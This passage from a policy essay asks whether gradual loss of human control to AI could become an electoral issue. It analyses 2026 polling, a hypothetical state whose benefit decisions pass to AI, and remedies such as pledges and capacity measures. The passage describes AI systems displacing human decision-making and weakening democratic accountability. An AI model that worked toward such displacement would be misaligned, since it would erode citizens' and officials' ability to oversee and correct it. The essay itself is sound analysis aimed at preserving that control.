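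| AI has a negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos, August and September) | 36% | 39% |
| Trust Democrats on AI (NBC News, March; AP-NORC, September) | 19% | 23% |
| Trust Republicans on AI (same polls) | 20% | 21% |
| Name technology as the main problem (Gallup, July and September) | under 0.5% | 1% |

The Reuters/Ipsos figures come from The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The September figure was the highest since the series began in March. But the September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if August's was about the same size, a difference of nearly four points could arise by chance. August is also a poor baseline because the break-in was already public by then.

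The apparent doubling in Gallup's figures is even weaker evidence. Gallup (2026) interviewed people from 1 to 19 July, mostly before the break-in became public. With samples of about 1,000, a change of up to about 0.8 points is within sampling error. Gallup would need roughly 4,700 interviews in each poll to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.5% to 1%. It had also recorded 1% in April, before any of these incidents. Before rounding, the increase in the sample must have been less than 1.5 points.

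Inflation provides an example of a clear change in voters' priorities. Rowland reports that the share of voters who put it among their top three issues rose from 41% in August to 46% in October, in two surveys of about 2,500 people each.

Ignorance is not a good explanation, since 69% of respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news that AI companies wanted a slowdown. The incidents may have changed which dangers people thought of. In the October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 73% said there was a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65% for job losses. There is no earlier reading of the same question to show how much of this concern was new.

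If concern did rise over the summer, it may not have lasted, since Navigator Research found a recovery in AI's favourability in early October. By then Trump had called the warnings a "hoax".

There is also little sign that the incidents changed how candidates behaved. Mark Warner, Alex Bores and opponents of data centres were already campaigning on AI before July. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon called for federal action, but The Straits Times noted in September that little had come of such calls, and the House was in recess until November, so its members did not have to vote. Better evidence would come from counting the television advertisements that mentioned human control of AI, and not just data centres, in the weeks before and after the break-in.

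The summer is only one case, and it was mild for ordinary people. Fukushima came sixteen days before an election in which the parties disagreed about nuclear power, while the Hugging Face break-in became public almost sixteen weeks before one in which most voters saw no clear difference on AI. Voters would also find nine days without benefit payments much harder to ignore than an attack on a technology company.

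### Tying control to other concerns

Advocates could attach loss of control to something that already affects votes. Downs noticed that parts of a forgotten problem can regain attention when they become attached to a new one.

Jobs are the most natural choice, and not only because so many people worry about them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments have served their citizens partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and staff the army and police. They compare a state that lives on AI profits to one that lives on oil revenue, which can be less attentive to its people. If they are right, voters who defend human jobs also defend some of their own power over the government.

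The drawback is that the most obvious remedy for lost jobs is money. The imagined state could give its caseworkers generous pensions, or pay everyone an income from a tax on AI companies. People would be better off, but they would depend more on the state while it depended less on them.

Parents of both parties can agree about children. In the imagined state, the AI decides which reports of child abuse detectives investigate first. If it ranked one terrible case too low, people would ask who was in charge. But the resulting law would probably put people back in charge of child-abuse cases only, and leave the AI's role in benefits and bills unchanged.

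It is easy to make voters angry at corporate power, and 25% of voters in Rowland's October poll put government corruption among their top three issues. A campaign against an AI company also has a recognizable opponent, but it overlooks that a state can lose control to a system it built itself. If the government took over the company's software in year eight, everything in the table above would stay the same.

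Loss of control to AI could also become part of the argument about democracy. Mediafax's *Americanii s-au întors împotriva lui Trump* reports that about 70% of voters in the AP's election poll thought Congress did too little to check the president's power. People who dislike unchecked power may not want an AI to have it either. But the voters who called democracy the top issue were overwhelmingly Democrats, so this argument would probably win over few Republicans.

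### A slogan or a pledge

The message "people should decide" would turn gradual loss of control from a hard issue into an easy one, in Carmines and Stimson's sense, so it could reach voters who pay little attention to politics.

A state could also easily satisfy the slogan without changing much. Suppose it requires a person to approve every benefit decision and hires four people to do it. Each would have to approve about 400 decisions in a working day, or one every 72 seconds. The AI would then be making the decisions in practice, even though a person was legally responsible for making them.

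A specific pledge makes it clearer to voters where a candidate stands. Since 1986, Americans for Tax Reform has asked candidates to promise in writing to oppose tax increases, and most Republicans in Congress have signed. Voters can blame a candidate who signs the pledge and then breaks it. George H. W. Bush made a similar promise in 1988 and broke it in office, and his opponents reminded voters of it throughout the 1992 campaign.

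An equivalent for the imagined state might read, "For two weeks every year, the state will decide benefits without AI." Anyone could check whether this happened. The exercise would also be a small focusing event, scheduled by the government, that could reveal a loss of control before a failure did.

About 15,400 people apply in two weeks, and some of them would wait longer for their money. An opponent could fairly ask why they should suffer for a principle. A fixed promise may also become outdated as AI systems change. If every candidate signs, the pledge will not affect anyone's vote, but advocates will get the policy without having to win an election over it.

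### Measuring how much AI decides

*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes regularly measuring human influence, using figures such as the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and AI's share of the economy, counted separately from labour and capital. A state could publish similar figures for benefits, policing and legislation.

The best argument that a statistic could make gradual loss of control a voting issue is that slow problems need indicators and round numbers get attention. DeLeo and colleagues observe that during the COVID-19 pandemic, people seemed to respond more to milestones such as 100,000 deaths than to each day's count. "AI now writes more than half of our laws" would be a good headline, and it would link the problem to a specific date and the governor in office at the time.

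But Kingdon found that indicators often fail to get attention by themselves. The US government publishes its debt constantly, yet few voters treat it as a priority. Concern about inflation rose between August and October even though the latest published rate was 3.4% both times. Petrol prices were rising quickly, and drivers evidently reacted to those rather than to the official statistics.

The share of decisions that AI makes could also mislead. Staff might easily take over again in an office where AI makes 90% of decisions, but be unable to in one where it makes 50%. A better measure would be how many applications staff can decide correctly in a day without the AI, compared with how many arrive. Few voters would follow that figure, but a union, a journalist or a rival candidate could use it.

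Of these approaches, the pledge best meets the requirements because it gives voters a visible test and a politician to hold responsible. Measuring what staff can do alone would make the pledge harder to fake. Linking control to jobs or children would bring in many more voters, but with a greater risk that the resulting policy would not address gradual loss of control.

### How success could go wrong

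A campaign could win votes and still fail to preserve control. After the nine-day failure in year six, voters would demand that it never happen again, and the cheapest way to promise that would be to buy a second AI system as a backup. Payments would become more reliable, but the state would have even less reason to keep its caseworkers. Birkland (2018) warns against assuming that events speed up policies that address the real problem.

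A campaign could also divide the parties. The October poll that The Pulse of NH describes suggests that some versions of the issue are more likely to do this than others.

| Share who see a high risk from AI | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can't make their own decisions without AI | 68% | 55% | 13 points |
| Human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| More economic inequality | 66% | 36% | 30 points |

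Majorities in both parties worry about dependence on AI. If Democrats made it their issue, many Republicans would probably adopt their own leaders' view, as Lenz's work suggests, and senators could no longer vote almost unanimously to protect state AI laws. But if the parties agree, voters can't use the issue to choose between them. Advocates could reduce this problem by campaigning mainly in primaries, where voters can act on the issue without voting against their party.

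Murray Edelman argued in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) that many laws reassure the public while organized interests get the benefits that matter. A law requiring a human signature on every decision, for example, could calm the public without doing much.

Legislators who respond to a crisis without trying to prevent the next one aren't always being cynical. Congress passed eleven laws on COVID-19 between March and the autumn of 2020, some of them enormous, and DeLeo and colleagues found that they dealt with the effects of the pandemic instead of trying to prevent another one. People needed that help immediately. But new legislation after a crisis doesn't prove that a government has learned from it, and voters who see a bill signed may reasonably think the problem has been solved.

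### When elections lose their force

Kulveit and colleagues warn that voting may become less effective as people lose control. Politicians may rely on AI to recommend laws, draft them and interpret existing ones. A government that no longer depends on its citizens' work and taxes has less reason to listen to them, and one with automated police has less to fear from protests.

Suppose voters in the imagined state become alarmed only in year ten and elect a governor who promises to put people back in charge. The AI drafts her bill, and no lawyer on her staff can check it. She also needs caseworkers, but nobody in the state has done that job for years. The companies that run the systems now pay much of the state's tax and warn that they may leave. As a result, she can carry out only a small part of what she promised.

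As an illustration, the effect of votes can be written as the share of people who vote on the issue times the share of their wishes that officials can still carry out.

| Year | Vote on the issue | Officials can still carry out | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 5% | 60% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 20% | 10% | 2.0 |

The issue is four times as important to voters in year ten as in year five, but their votes have less effect. If 5% had voted on it in year one, the effect would have been 5.0, which is higher than in any row of the table.

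The main reply to the timing problem is that a fairly small number of voters could prevent the loss if they acted early, and the laws and offices they won might survive after everyone else lost interest. There may also be more time than the table implies. If AI progress stalled at year five, a possibility that *Why do we need social singularity?* raises, voters would still have 60% of their power.

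The reply is sound, but it depends on people voting on the issue when they have the least evidence of harm and the most to gain from the AI. Advocates would do best to ask for something cheap. In year one, keeping 60 caseworkers practised at applying the rules by hand would cost the state about $5 million a year, which a legislature could approve in an ordinary budget. If the state waited until year ten, it would have to train 900 people who had never applied the rules by hand.
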